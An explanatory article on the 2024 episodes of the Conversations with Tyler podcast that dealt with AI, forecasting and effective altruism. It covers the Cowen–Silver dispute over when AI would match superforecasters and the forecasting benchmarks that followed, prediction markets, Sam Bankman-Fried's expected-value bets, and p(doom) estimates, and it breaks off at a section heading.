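# Conversations with Tyler in 2024: AI, forecasting and effective altruism

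## What was the podcast, and which 2024 episodes dealt with AI, forecasting and effective altruism?

*Conversations with Tyler* is a podcast in which Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, interviews scholars, writers, investors and occasionally politicians. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at the same university, produces the podcast, which began in 2015. Cowen also writes the blog *Marginal Revolution* with a colleague, Alex Tabarrok. In his book *The Great Stagnation* (2011), he argued that technological progress and growth in rich countries had slowed since about 1970. According to the podcast's feed, a new conversation comes out every other Wednesday (Conversations with Tyler, 2024).

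Cowen made 30 episodes in 2024, counting the year-end retrospective he recorded with Jeff Holmes, one of his producers. Most were not about AI. The conductor Masaaki Suzuki talked about Bach, the historian Stephen Kotkin about Stalin, and the biographer Paula Byrne about Thomas Hardy and his marriages. In the retrospective, Holmes listed the five guests whose episodes had the most audio downloads, in order: the investor Peter Thiel, the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt, the election forecaster Nate Silver, the payments writer Patrick McKenzie and the psychologist Paul Bloom. Thiel's episode broke the show's first-day and first-week records.

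The ranking is only a rough measure of audience. Holmes put the gap between Thiel's episode and a mid-ranked one at only 20 or 30 percent over the first week or month. He also left out YouTube, where one episode can get ten times the views of another if the algorithm recommends it. Listeners hear about two-thirds of an episode on average, and Silver's exchange with Cowen about AI and forecasting comes after that point, so a fair part of the audience probably never reached it.

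### How Cowen interviews

Cowen reads a great deal before each interview, then asks short questions on many subjects and rarely stays with one for long. In Conversations with Tyler's *Nate Silver on Risk-takers, Politicians, and Poker Players (Ep. 219)*, he asks why betting sites limit Silver's wagers, whether the basketball player Joel Embiid will ever win a title, what is the stupidest risk Silver would take, and whether political leaders should take more drugs. The exchange about AI forecasters follows a question about one-term presidents, and a few minutes later Cowen asks why businesses care so little about predictions.

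Guests remark on Cowen's interviewing style. In *Marc Andreessen on AI and Dynamism (Ep. 206- BONUS)*, Andreessen, a venture capitalist, had to begin by choosing a Beethoven symphony as his entrance music, and joked that this was how Cowen intimidates his guests into submission. Michael Nielsen, a physicist who helped to pioneer quantum computing, said in *Michael Nielsen on Collaboration, Quantum Computing, and Civilization's Fragility (Ep. 213)* that he came on partly because Cowen would ask him things nobody else would. Cowen likes to finish by asking what the guest will learn about next. When he asked Thiel, who says he keeps returning to a few core ideas, Thiel replied that such questions were projections of Cowen's own personality. Holmes and Cowen joke that the show has no actual conversations in it.

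All this limits what the transcripts can prove about anyone's views. Guests who name a probability or a number of years have usually had only a few seconds to think, and Cowen seldom asks how they reached it. If a guest leaves an objection unanswered, that may only be because Cowen changed the subject. Cowen's own opinions are also hard to infer, because he often asks a question by arguing a position he may not hold. At one point he invited Thiel to explain what was wrong with an argument that the two of them ought to be woke. When he labels a guess as his own, as he did with Silver, it seems fair to treat it as his view.

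Jonathan Haidt's *The Anxious Generation* blames smartphones and social media for a rise in mental illness among teenagers. In Conversations with Tyler's *Jonathan Haidt on Adjusting to Smartphones and Social Media (Ep. 209)*, Cowen argued that AI would soon solve the screen-time problem. An AI agent would read the internet and the day's messages for a child and write a digest, and screen time might fall to a half or a third within two or three years. Haidt replied that the harm lies in what the phone displaces (play, sleep, time with friends), and that his students stay on TikTok because everyone else is on it. He expected AI companions to make this trap more enticing. Cowen kept returning to his argument. The two were partly discussing different problems, since a digest helps someone who wants information from a screen, and Haidt's teenagers mostly want not to be left out. Cowen fairly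 called the conversation contentious in the title of his post about it, Marginal Revolution's *My contentious Conversation with Jonathan Haidt* (2024). But the interview shows Haidt defending his view under pressure, which guests did much less in the other interviews.

### The relevant episodes

Five recordings cover AI, forecasting and effective altruism (a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good) most fully. The Haidt and McKenzie interviews each have a shorter passage on AI.

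| Guest | Recorded | Released | Relevant matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrick McKenzie | October 26, 2023 | January 10, 2024 | One answer on whether AI might end the world |
| Marc Andreessen | January 30, 2024 | March 13, 2024 | What AI will change, who gains from it, and how governments should treat it |
| Jonathan Haidt | February 14, 2024 | April 2024 | Whether AI will reduce children's screen time |
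| Peter Thiel | February 21, 2024 | April 17, 2024 | Catastrophic risks, world government, and AI's effect on jobs and power |
| Michael Nielsen | March 24, 2024 | May 29, 2024 | AI in science, dangerous technologies, surveillance, and why he did not join OpenAI |
| Nate Silver | July 22, 2024 | August 21, 2024 | AI as a forecaster, prediction markets, effective altruism and Sam Bankman-Fried |
| Retrospective, with Jeff Holmes | December 17, 2024 | December 25, 2024 | Cowen's marks for his own past predictions, and his opinion of the newest AI models |

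McKenzie spoke briefly about AI in Conversations with Tyler's *Patrick McKenzie on Navigating Complex Systems (Ep. 201)*. Asked what could make historians a century from now regard the internet as a mistake, he said that nobody should dismiss the idea of AI ending the world out of hand, though he would not put a very high chance on it. He added that he had no developed view.

Several of the guests had a stake in what they were discussing. Andreessen's episode was a bonus, recorded at the American Dynamism Summit, which his own firm, Andreessen Horowitz, put on. The firm's page for the talk, a16z's *America Needs More Techno-Optimism* (2024), calls it a fireside chat. He was speaking to a sympathetic audience about an industry he invests in, and nearly every question was on technology or policy, a much narrower range than in a normal episode. Thiel, another technology investor, spoke before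 a live audience in Miami, and an audience member, not Cowen, prompted his plainest statement on AI and human extinction. Silver told Cowen that he was consulting for Polymarket, a prediction market, and was therefore "officially a champion" of such markets.

The recording dates matter more than the release dates because a forecast starts on the day someone makes it. Nielsen spoke on March 24, and Conversations with Tyler (2024) released the episode more than nine weeks later. McKenzie's interview took place in 2023. Silver spoke with Cowen the day after Joe Biden left the presidential race, so they were still adjusting to Kamala Harris as the likely candidate.

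### AI in 2024, and the terms the guests use

Most of the AI talk on the show concerns large language models, which are AI systems trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. ChatGPT runs on one. The model uses the numbers it learned in training to work out which fragment of text is likely to come next, adds a fragment, and repeats. Andreessen told his audience that a machine is fed close to everything people have written, builds a giant matrix of numbers, and answers a question by searching across all that material for the best path. His description of training is about right, but his description of answering is misleading, because the model has no stored library to search.

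At the start of 2024, the best public models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, could write fluent prose and working code and pass a bar exam, but they made up facts and often lost track of long chains of reasoning. In September, OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. By the December retrospective, Cowen was calling its stronger version, o1 pro, the best model and saying that it beat humans at most things.

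An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. A war that killed millions but left the survivors able to rebuild would not count. P(doom), a term that began partly as a joke, is a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable catastrophe. People use different definitions and time limits, so two people with different numbers may disagree less than it appears. Much of the worry about AI comes from the rationalists, a community centred on the San Francisco Bay Area and online forums that studies how to reason well. The rationalists overlap with the effective altruists but have different aims, though Thiel tends to treat the two as one group. An effective altruist may, for example, spend a career on malaria or farm animals and never think much about AI.

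"Superforecaster" is the psychologist Philip Tetlock's term for people who predict world events consistently better than others in scored contests. A common scoring method is the Brier score, which squares the difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who says 80 percent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. The lowest average over many questions wins, so a single bold prediction that comes true doesn't make someone a superforecaster.

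In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract pays a dollar and trades at 60 cents, the price implies a probability of roughly 60 percent, provided enough informed people are trading and don't mind tying up their money until the outcome is known.

Expected value is the average of the possible results of a choice, each weighted by its probability. If a $100 bet on a coin toss returns $300 for heads and nothing for tails, its expected value is $150, so on average it is a very good bet. But a gambler who stakes everything on it ten times in a row has one chance in 1,024 of finishing with any money, even though the expected value of the whole run is almost 58 times the starting sum. Poker players use expected value, but they also take much more care not to go broke than the best-known effective altruist of the early 2020s did.

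### FTX and *On the Edge*

Sam Bankman-Fried founded FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, and became effective altruism's most famous donor. Cowen interviewed him on the show in 2022, while his reputation was still high. That November, customers rushed to withdraw their deposits and FTX could not pay, because billions of dollars of their money had gone to Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm. FTX filed for bankruptcy within days. A New York jury convicted him of fraud and conspiracy on November 2, 2023, a week after McKenzie's interview with Cowen, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison on March 28, 2024. A trial court had already decided his guilt when Silver came on the show, so Silver and Cowen could talk instead about what sort of risk-taker Bankman-Fried had been and why so many clever people had trusted him.

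Silver had interviewed Bankman-Fried for *On the Edge: The Art of Risking Everything*, which came out in August 2024. Before he became known for forecasting elections on his website FiveThirtyEight, Silver played online poker for a living. He spent three years on the book and talked to about 200 people, starting with a trip to a poker tournament at a casino in Hollywood, Florida. The book is organised around what he calls the River, a group of analytical, competitive risk-takers. They range from poker players through hedge funds and venture capital to what he calls the upstream end, where he puts effective altruism and rationalism. The trait he found most often was an appetite for risk together with a very analytical mind, which he told Cowen was a powerful combination.

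Cowen immediately objected that these groups are very different. Silver had already granted that they don't think exactly alike, and he added that effective altruists are less competitive than the rest. That is a sizeable concession, since the River is a category built on competitiveness. It probably works better as a description of shared habits, such as thinking in probabilities and looking for an edge, than as a claim that its members would judge the same bet the same way.

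*On the Edge* also has a good deal about AI, including reasons for optimism and pessimism about p(doom), but Silver had sent the book to the printer about six months before the interview. He told Cowen that he had since become a little less convinced that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, was inevitable.

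## How soon did Cowen and Silver expect AI to forecast as well as people, and who was closer?

Silver expressed his doubts about superintelligence when Cowen asked how long it would be before AIs predict better than Silver does. Cowen suggested that an AI might interview Silver for half an hour about the next presidential election, then make the forecast without him. Silver would get a small fee. Cowen called this a Centaur model, after the chess teams that pair a person with a computer.

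Silver didn't name a date at first. He said on Conversations with Tyler that AI might take longer to match people at election forecasting than at most kinds of prediction. He found the problem oddly hard because the mathematics is fairly complex, the data are sparse, and the forecaster often has to make judgement calls on incomplete information. Americans held only 22 presidential elections between 1936, when Gallup began polling them, and this conversation, which isn't many for learning how far polls go wrong.

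Silver then said that AI might plateau at the level of a very smart human generalist, so Cowen asked an easier question: how long until an AI is as good as one of Tetlock's superforecasters? Cowen's own guess was three to four years, "Closer to three, maybe even two." Silver said he would take the over, meaning he expected it to take longer. Cowen asked whether he meant five years or 200, and Silver said 15 or 20.

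Cowen guessed that AI would match superforecasters between July 2026 and July 2028, and Silver guessed it would do so between 2039 and 2044. Silver will be closer only if AI trails superforecasters until about 2034.

Silver gave two more reasons. He found it plausible that large language models reveal more about the mathematical structure of language than about the intelligence of AI, in which case fluent prose is poor evidence of judgement. He also thought life experience helps with prediction. An AI is surely better than people at predicting who will answer a spam email, because it can learn from millions of records, but less structured questions are hard for both. The plateau he described doesn't help his case, because superforecasters are very smart human generalists, and an AI stuck at that level would still match them.

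### Silver's return in July 2025

Silver returned to Conversations with Tyler a year later to mark the paperback of *On the Edge*. In that episode, *Nate Silver on Life’s Mixed Strategies*, recorded on July 23, 2025, Cowen reminded him of his forecast but gave it as "at least 10 to 15 years", five years shorter than the original. Silver didn't correct him and said it was probably about right. He put AI's progress since their last conversation at about the 40th percentile of what he had expected. Cowen now said one to two years and pointed out that this was the same prediction as before. According to the episode's summary, Silver expects superforecasters to stay ahead of AI for the next decade.

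Silver's main new argument was that the world keeps changing, while a mathematics problem does not. Poker players have to adjust to opponents who are adjusting to them, and the language models of the time were very bad at poker, though specialised programs called solvers played it very well. He also suspected the AI companies of teaching to the test, since solving famous contest problems brings prestige. Cowen replied that a test covers what people think is important, so the companies ought to teach that.

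Cowen thought that if five superforecasters wrote a five-page prompt for GPT-5, which OpenAI was about to release, AI would already forecast as well as people. He said superforecasters have good methods and discipline but aren't Einsteins. Silver wasn't sure that anyone can train on a thought process. He reckoned that studying the taste of his partner, an artist with a very good eye, might get him to a B+ understanding of art. He added that in markets, a B+ trader is often on the losing side.

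The best evidence available that summer favoured Silver. In the second quarter of 2025, the forecasting platform Metaculus compared ten of its professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals won by 20 points per question, with a p-value of 0.00001, and the bots did no better than in 2024.

### How the bots caught up

Cowen's forecast has turned out far closer. Metaculus has repeated its comparison under the name FutureEval. Developers enter their own bots for prize money, and Metaculus' *FutureEval* has hand-picked professionals forecast a subset of the same questions. The spring 2026 round had 173 bots and 297 scored questions, according to Metaculus. The bot team's score against the professionals is zero if the two sides are equally accurate and negative if the professionals are ahead. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the whole series:

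| Season | Bot team's score per question | Did the professionals win with statistical significance? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | -11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | -8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | -17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | -20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | -1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | -0.26 | No |

The summer result is a statistical tie. Its p-value is 0.935, so if the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94 percent of the time. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* gives a 95 percent confidence interval of -4.87 to 2.37 for the spring gap, so the uncertainty was wider than the gap.

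But when Wilson ranked bots and professionals individually for the summer, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in spring. The best bots had caught up with a team of very good people, but the typical bot hadn't, and a pooled team of all 274 bots scored -12.08, much worse than the team of ten.

The Metaculus Cup, a different contest, is open to anyone, posts new topical questions each week and offers $5,000 in prizes. De Neufville (2026) reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that on August 20, 2026, with the summer Cup still running, a bot called laertes was leading with 661 points to the best human's 621, and bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company, so he isn't neutral, but a year earlier he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on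 social and political questions. He now thought they were close. In November the blogger Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, named the Cup as one of the places where AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people.

A rank in the Cup depends partly on how many questions an entrant answers, and a bot can easily answer them all. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports the placings of bots that Metaculus built on ordinary commercial models. One finished 37th of 551 in summer 2025, but it was also 37th among the 51 entrants who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, so it had mostly beaten people who took part less. Participation can't explain laertes's lead in August, though, because laertes was also ahead of the humans who had answered most of the questions.

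### The superforecasters themselves

Cowen and Silver were arguing about superforecasters, and only ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, tests AI against superforecasters. Some of its questions come from data series, such as share prices and economic statistics, and others come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Early on, in *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024), which used 1,000 questions, the best models only roughly matched the median of ordinary forecasters.

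In October 2025 Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, presented an updated ForecastBench as evidence on the dispute between Silver and Cowen. They used the estimates from the second conversation, which were 10 to 15 years for Silver and one to two for Cowen. Superforecasters were still ahead, scoring 0.081 to the best model's 0.101 (lower is better), but the trend suggested that Cowen was more likely to be right. Cowen shared this in Marginal Revolution's *From the Forecasting Research Institute* (2025), adding that Tetlock had told him their best guess was sometime in 2026. A month later *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reported that the system of that name had achieved results statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. On 1,610 harder questions from a busy prediction market, however, the system did slightly worse than the market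 price.

Tetlock's guess was a good one. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* ranked a system from the company Cassi AI first among the AI entries. The system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model weigh their reasoning. The institute could not distinguish the system's accuracy from the superforecasters' (p = 0.41), and the same was true of entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. On the market questions, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast, which no AI had done before. The institute described the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead.

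Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts date from a single round in 2024, so the institute has to extrapolate statistically to compare them with new models. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and updated little, though they normally argue with each other and revise their forecasts. These are serious objections, and the institute had already conceded the first. It promised a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. In the AI's favor, a commenter on Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* noted that the benchmark compares a single AI with the median of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than any one member. That makes the test harder for the AI than the one Cowen proposed, which was to match one superforecaster.

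Good Judgment also complained that AI models were copying market prices. On market questions the AI sees the current price, and one model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench in August and found that none had reliably beaten the market price. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. The complaint is fair, but it doesn't show that the superforecasters were better, because they hadn't reliably beaten the price on these questions either.

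Each of these tests compares AI with a different group of people. ForecastBench uses the right people, but their forecasts are two years old. Metaculus's professionals are forecasting now and are probably the closest substitute. The Cup's entrants include some very strong forecasters and many casual ones. No single result settles the matter, but all three moved in the same direction within about a year, which makes it hard to attribute the change to one flawed baseline.

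Even if Good Judgment is right that teams of superforecasters still have an edge over AI, Silver's estimate of 15 to 20 years looks much too long. Many others also underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts of AI with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most.

### Elections, Silver's own ground

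Silver's claim about elections is harder to check because nobody seems to have published a scored comparison of his forecasts and AI forecasts for the US midterms of November 3, 2026, which would have been a good test. The closest is an informal experiment by Wheeler (2026), *I Asked Ten AIs to Call the Midterms*. Two weeks before the vote, Wheeler had ten chatbots read the polls and betting markets and name the winners. All ten chose the Democrats for both chambers. Without the polls, six predicted that the Republicans would keep the Senate. Chatbots clearly rely on polls, but so does Silver. The chatbots also gave no probabilities, so their picks can't be scored like forecasts.

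Silver's own model did well. It gave the Democrats a 96 percent chance of winning the House, which they won easily. *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election* (Morris, 2026) compared that figure with other forecasts, including Polymarket's 94.5 percent. Morris runs a rival model, but in *The New York Times finds FiftyPlusOne was the most accurate forecaster* (Morris, 2026) he ranked Silver's first for calibration on individual Senate races, meaning that its probabilities best matched how often candidates won.

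Superforecasters also did well in the election. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) gives them an average Brier score of 0.086 over 16 races, against 0.101 for Polymarket. That assumes a Democratic win in Alaska, which was still too close to call, but the superforecasters' lead would widen if the Republican won. The two favoured different candidates only in Iowa, where the superforecasters gave the Democrat a 52 percent chance and Polymarket gave him 43 percent, and he won. The sample is small, and Good Judgment did the scoring itself. Silver may still be right that elections are one of the last things AI will learn to forecast better than he does.

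### The Math Olympiad forecasts

In the 2024 conversation, Cowen supported his short timeline by citing someone working on the problem who expected AI to win Math Olympiads within a year. Cowen said the forecast could be wrong but that he took it pretty seriously. A year later he told Silver that AI had just produced a gold-medal performance, but he remembered the forecast as his own. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 out of 42 at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, equivalent to solving five of the six problems, and AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts the prediction of a gold medal as a hit. Many contestants get gold each year, so the forecast came true if "win" means a gold medal, but not if it means first place.

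Five months before Silver's interview, Thiel repeated a slower forecast that has proved too cautious. In Conversations with Tyler's *Political Theology*, he said people had told him that AI models would be able to solve all the US Math Olympiad problems within three to five years, which he took as bad news for people whose strength is mathematics. The three-year mark is February 2027. Solving five of the six problems at the international contest wouldn't meet the standard of "all", but AI has since gone well beyond school contests. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, reported in June that the best model had solved six or seven of ten research-level problems.

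### Why businesses ignore prediction markets

After the argument about AI, Cowen asked Silver why prediction markets work in politics and sports but are weak elsewhere, which had puzzled him for 20 years. Businesses, he said, don't seem to care much about most predictions. Silver thought this might be changing. Some financial firms he had talked to were thinking carefully about political risk, and he suspected that the markets had only recently reached the volume they need for efficient prices. Cowen wasn't satisfied. He said that whether China will invade Taiwan is a truly important commercial question, but the markets on it hardly change his mind.

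Silver answered that such bets take too long to pay. A good sports bettor's edge is often only 2 or 3 percent. With a 3 percent edge, a $1,000 bet on next season's NBA champion returns $1,030 on average after a year, $50 less than the same money would in stocks returning 8 percent. The same edge on this weekend's game is well worth having, because stocks would take about three months to earn 2 percent and four and a half to earn 3. Cowen objected that a year isn't very long and that the return on Treasury bills wasn't that high, but it was about 5 percent at the time, still more than the edge.

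The same arithmetic helps answer a question Cowen asked in 2025. Markets had at times put Donald Trump's chance of being the next Republican presidential nominee at 6 or 7 percent, while Silver put it at 2 percent. Someone who trusts Silver's estimate can bet against Trump by paying 93 cents for a contract worth 98 cents on average, a gain of about 5 percent. But the money stays locked up for about three years, and stocks returning 8 percent a year would gain 26 percent in that time, so few people have a reason to correct the price and it can stay wrong.

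This explains the traders' behavior better than the businesses'. A company with factories in Taiwan can read the market price for an invasion without placing a bet. If nobody is paid enough to keep that price accurate, the company and Cowen are right to ignore it. But Silver didn't explain why companies that need the forecast don't put up the money to make such a market worth trading in.

Silver was still consulting for Polymarket in 2025, but he was fairly frank about its mistakes. He told Cowen that Polymarket had initially given Zohran Mamdani, then running for mayor of New York, a 7 percent chance of winning the Democratic presidential nomination, although Mamdani was born in Uganda and can't be president.

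He was right about volume. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), Alexander writes that prediction markets had grown from an obscure hobby into a multi-billion-dollar industry by mid-2026. The extra money hasn't made them clearly better than election models. Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026) quotes a New York Times analysis in which the markets did no better than election forecasts for most of the midterm race, and did better only near the end, as the forecasts and polls became outdated.

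Businesses may end up getting their predictions from AI instead. A team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, and prediction markets cover only a small range of questions of general interest. An AI forecaster can take on whatever question a company has. But companies often need conditional forecasts, such as how an invasion of Taiwan would affect the price of chips. Whether AI can make such forecasts is first on Alexander's list of open problems in AI forecasting.

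## What did the guests say about effective altruism and the risk of catastrophe?

Cowen and Silver disagreed about AI forecasters, but both said on Conversations with Tyler that they mostly like effective altruism. Cowen still found effective altruists and rationalists a bit clueless, perhaps systematically. He said he regularly sees "some epistemic defect" in them, a flaw in how they form beliefs, but he didn't say what it was. Silver suggested that they trust people too easily, whereas poker players learn to spot bluffers because they have watched plenty of clever people win a couple of tournaments, sound convincing and turn out to be nothing special.

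Silver explained this at more length in September 2024 on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity that grew out of effective altruism. He said that people in the other fields he wrote about get feedback and face the consequences of their mistakes, while effective altruists have less at stake personally and so learn less about the limits of their models.

Cowen had been harsher in November 2022, just after FTX collapsed. In a *Marginal Revolution* post, *A simple point about existential risk*, he noted that hardly anyone connected with the Future Fund, Bankman-Fried's grant-making foundation, had foreseen the threat to the fund's own existence. He therefore doubted that they could predict existential risks to far more complex systems.

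Many people with money at stake trusted Bankman-Fried too. Silver mentioned the praise from Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm, and traders left billions of dollars on Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX. But Tara Mac Aulay, who came from effective altruism and co-founded Alameda with him, quit before he started FTX, as did many of her colleagues. Silver says she thought he was a liability.

Cowen didn't foresee FTX's collapse either. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)* (2022), he contrasted Bankman-Fried with the effective altruists who would make "an okay number 17 in an organization" but never get a project going. He said that nobody understands a financial institution until they have found its hidden leverage, but he asked where it was in decentralised finance, not at FTX.

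Effective altruists weren't the only people who trusted Bankman-Fried too much, but they had more reason than most to check. He was a large part of their small world, and Silver thinks a movement that specialises in assessing risk should have assessed the risk he posed. 80,000 Hours had also presented him as a good example of an ambitious, high-impact career. On November 17, 2022, 80,000 Hours (2022) added a note to its old interview with him saying it no longer endorsed this.

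### Is impartial morality workable?

Cowen and Silver also object to the ethics of Peter Singer, the philosopher whose arguments inspired much of the movement. Singer holds that a stranger's suffering matters as much as a neighbour's. Silver worried that everything falls apart if people aren't a little partial, and Cowen agreed that there is "no incentive compatibility without some partiality." An arrangement is incentive-compatible if people do best for themselves by behaving as it requires. Favouring friends and allies gives others a reason to be good friends and allies, while someone who helps everybody equally, however they behave, is easy to exploit.

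On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Silver compared this to a football match between a team that trains hard and a team that thinks competition is destructive and just wants to kick the ball around, in which the first team wins every time. He said that with eight billion people in the world, somebody will eventually exploit any opening that a trusting movement leaves.

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Silver, replied that the early effective altruists had tried to keep the good part of utilitarianism, which is helping others when the benefit is large and the sacrifice small, and to drop the unpleasant parts. They also meant to rule out stealing. Silver accepted this in principle and thought that giving away 10 percent of one's income was a reasonable compromise with human nature.

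That is a large concession, because a donor who gives a tenth to strangers and keeps the rest for herself and her family is already very partial. The argument about incentives therefore counts much more against Singer's theory than against the average effective altruist. The argument does apply to the movement's institutions, which have to decide whom to trust with money and influence. Silver would break the movement up, as the US government broke up Standard Oil, so that groups with different aims could compete and criticise each other. But he didn't think anyone did philanthropy much better. He guessed that a donation for malaria nets does about 100,000 times as much good as one to Harvard's endowment.

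Silver was also almost ready to endorse rule utilitarianism, the view that people should follow whatever rules would have the best results if everyone followed them. Wiblin liked it in practice but raised a standard objection, that you can always make a rule more specific until it covers only the case at hand, which amounts to judging single acts again.

### Bankman-Fried's bet

When Cowen asked for a model of Bankman-Fried's risk-taking, Silver called him irresponsible and insane, and said he was quite literal about accepting a St. Petersburg bet. In that 18th-century puzzle, a casino tosses a coin until it lands tails and doubles the prize after every head. The expected prize is infinite, yet no sensible person would pay much to play.

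In Silver's version, a win multiplies everything of value by 2.00001 and a loss destroys it all. If the coin is fair, the expected value is half of 2.00001, or 1.000005 times what the player started with. Someone who cares only about expected value therefore accepts, and has to accept again after each win because the calculation is the same. After ten flips, the chance of having anything left is 1 in 1,024, while the expected value has risen by about 0.005 percent.

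In January 2022, Cowen had put a more generous version to Bankman-Fried, with a 51 percent chance of creating a second Earth and a 49 percent chance that everything disappears, played double or nothing repeatedly. Each round multiplies the expected number of Earths by 1.02. After ten rounds the expected number is about 1.22, but the chance that any Earth survives is about 1 in 840.

Bankman-Fried had just said he felt very strongly that a utilitarian should be risk-neutral about social welfare, which means caring about the average result and not the spread. He went along with the hypothetical after checking that the two Earths wouldn't interact, but he never said that he would play. When Cowen asked whether the game would lead him into nonexistence, he said it might lead to "an enormously valuable existence" instead.

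Silver later told 80,000 Hours that Bankman-Fried had promised Cowen he would press the button repeatedly at 50/50, but Bankman-Fried's answer in the transcript is more guarded. Silver also spoke to Bankman-Fried five or six times before, during and after the bankruptcy, and heard him say consistently that people who won't risk ruin aren't maximising expected value. The sentencing judge, Lewis Kaplan, described Bankman-Fried as willing to flip a coin over the continued existence of life on Earth. Cowen (2024) reposted the judge's remark the same day, along with the exchange from his show, in *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization*.

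Even a risk-neutral player should recognise a flaw in the repeated game. One more round always raises the expected value, so a player who maximises expected value never stops. But a player who never stops is certain to lose everything, which makes the plan worthless. Bankman-Fried came close to this point when he told Cowen that expected-value arithmetic works well with finite numbers and that a lot of "really nasty things" happen with infinite ones.

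Professional gamblers avoid the problem by limiting their stakes. Silver mentioned the Kelly criterion, a formula for what share of a bankroll to bet so that it grows fastest in the long run, but didn't explain it. For a bet that pays even money, the share is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing. With Cowen's odds, that is 2 percent, so a bettor using the formula would stake only a fiftieth of the Earth.

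Bankman-Fried thought this sort of caution made sense for selfish people. A second million dollars does less for its owner than the first, but he planned to give his money away and claimed that the second $100 billion would do as much good as the first. Wiblin found this hard to believe because Bankman-Fried cared about fairly niche causes, and even $10 billion would be hard to spend on them. Bankman-Fried had told Cowen that he could see ways to spend billions a year extremely well. Even if he was right, that alone would not justify risking everything to become a trillionaire.

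In *Why Infinite Coin-Flipping is Bad*, the writer Sarah Constantin says she doesn't want to give up calculated risks or big ambitions because of FTX. She cites Vipul Naik, who thinks that effective altruists in general push young people too hard to take risks. Wiblin concluded that expected value should be one factor in a decision, alongside common sense and other people's opinions.

It isn't clear that the bet explains FTX. Silver told Wiblin that Bankman-Fried was bad at maximising expected value. When Silver asked whether he would take a hypothetical plea deal of two years in prison, Bankman-Fried said he would have to think about it, and Silver thinks that testifying added 10 or 15 years to his sentence. Wiblin suggested a simpler explanation, that Bankman-Fried didn't mind stealing. A risk-neutral trader who staked only his own money might well have gone broke, but he wouldn't have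 gone to prison. Bankman-Fried's attitude to risk may explain the size of his bets, but it doesn't explain why he lied to FTX's customers, who thought their deposits were safe. He stood to gain if Alameda's bets paid off, and the customers lost their money if the bets failed.

### Silver's p(doom)

P(doom) comes up once, briefly, in Silver's 2024 conversation with Cowen. Cowen joked that listeners who don't know the term deserve it, and neither man gave a number.

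Wiblin told Silver that *On the Edge* puts the risk of doom from AI at 2 to 20 percent, and Silver didn't dispute it. The range may be wide partly because people define doom differently. Silver pointed out that some people count futures in which everyone survives but AIs and a few chief executives make 90 percent of the decisions. According to a review of the book on the blog Bayesian Investor (2024), Silver listened carefully to Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known AI pessimist, but decided that he relies too much on one big idea. Silver prefers a range of less certain models, such as those of the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra.

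His range is consistent with a disagreement that Tetlock and his colleagues measured in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The median superforecaster gave about a 2 percent chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, and the median expert gave 12 percent. The medians for human extinction from AI were 0.4 and 3 percent. After months of argument, the two groups' estimates were hardly any closer.

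Silver doesn't think a risk of this size justifies stopping AI for decades. The book has a Technological Richter Scale, which is logarithmic like the earthquake scale, as Zvi notes in *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*. Silver told Wiblin that a magnitude 7 technology comes along once a decade, an 8 once a century and a 9 once a millennium, and he expects AI to rank very high. He said it would be selfish for people in rich countries to stop further progress while most of the world is still far from Norway's standard of living. He is more open to a temporary pause, and he would probably spend more than effective altruists do on reducing the danger.

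Wiblin agreed that poor people have the most to gain, but added that hardly anyone outside the United States and China has any say in how much risk the AI companies take. A person in Nigeria who would prefer more caution can do nothing about it.

This is quite close to the bet that Silver called insane. He said that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also thinks in terms of expected value, and that one source thought Altman might flip the coin at 90/10, though not at 50/50. Wiblin saw two important differences from FTX. First, Altman has said openly that AI could be catastrophic, so governments can intervene if they think he is taking too much risk. Second, the public would share in the gains if AI goes well.

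### Nielsen, Thiel and the vulnerable world

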